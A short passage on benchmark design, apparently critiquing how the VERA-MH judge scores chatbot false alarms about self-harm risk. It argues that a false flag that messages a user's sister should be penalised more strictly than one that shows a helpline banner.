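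The harm of a false alarm should also affect the score. When a chatbot flags a risk that isn't there, VERA-MH's judge rates this "suboptimal but low potential for harm". That rating is fair for a helpline banner, but not for a message that tells a user's sister about self-harm. If the same detector can trigger either, the team should count the false alarms for each response separately and set a stricter limit for the message.
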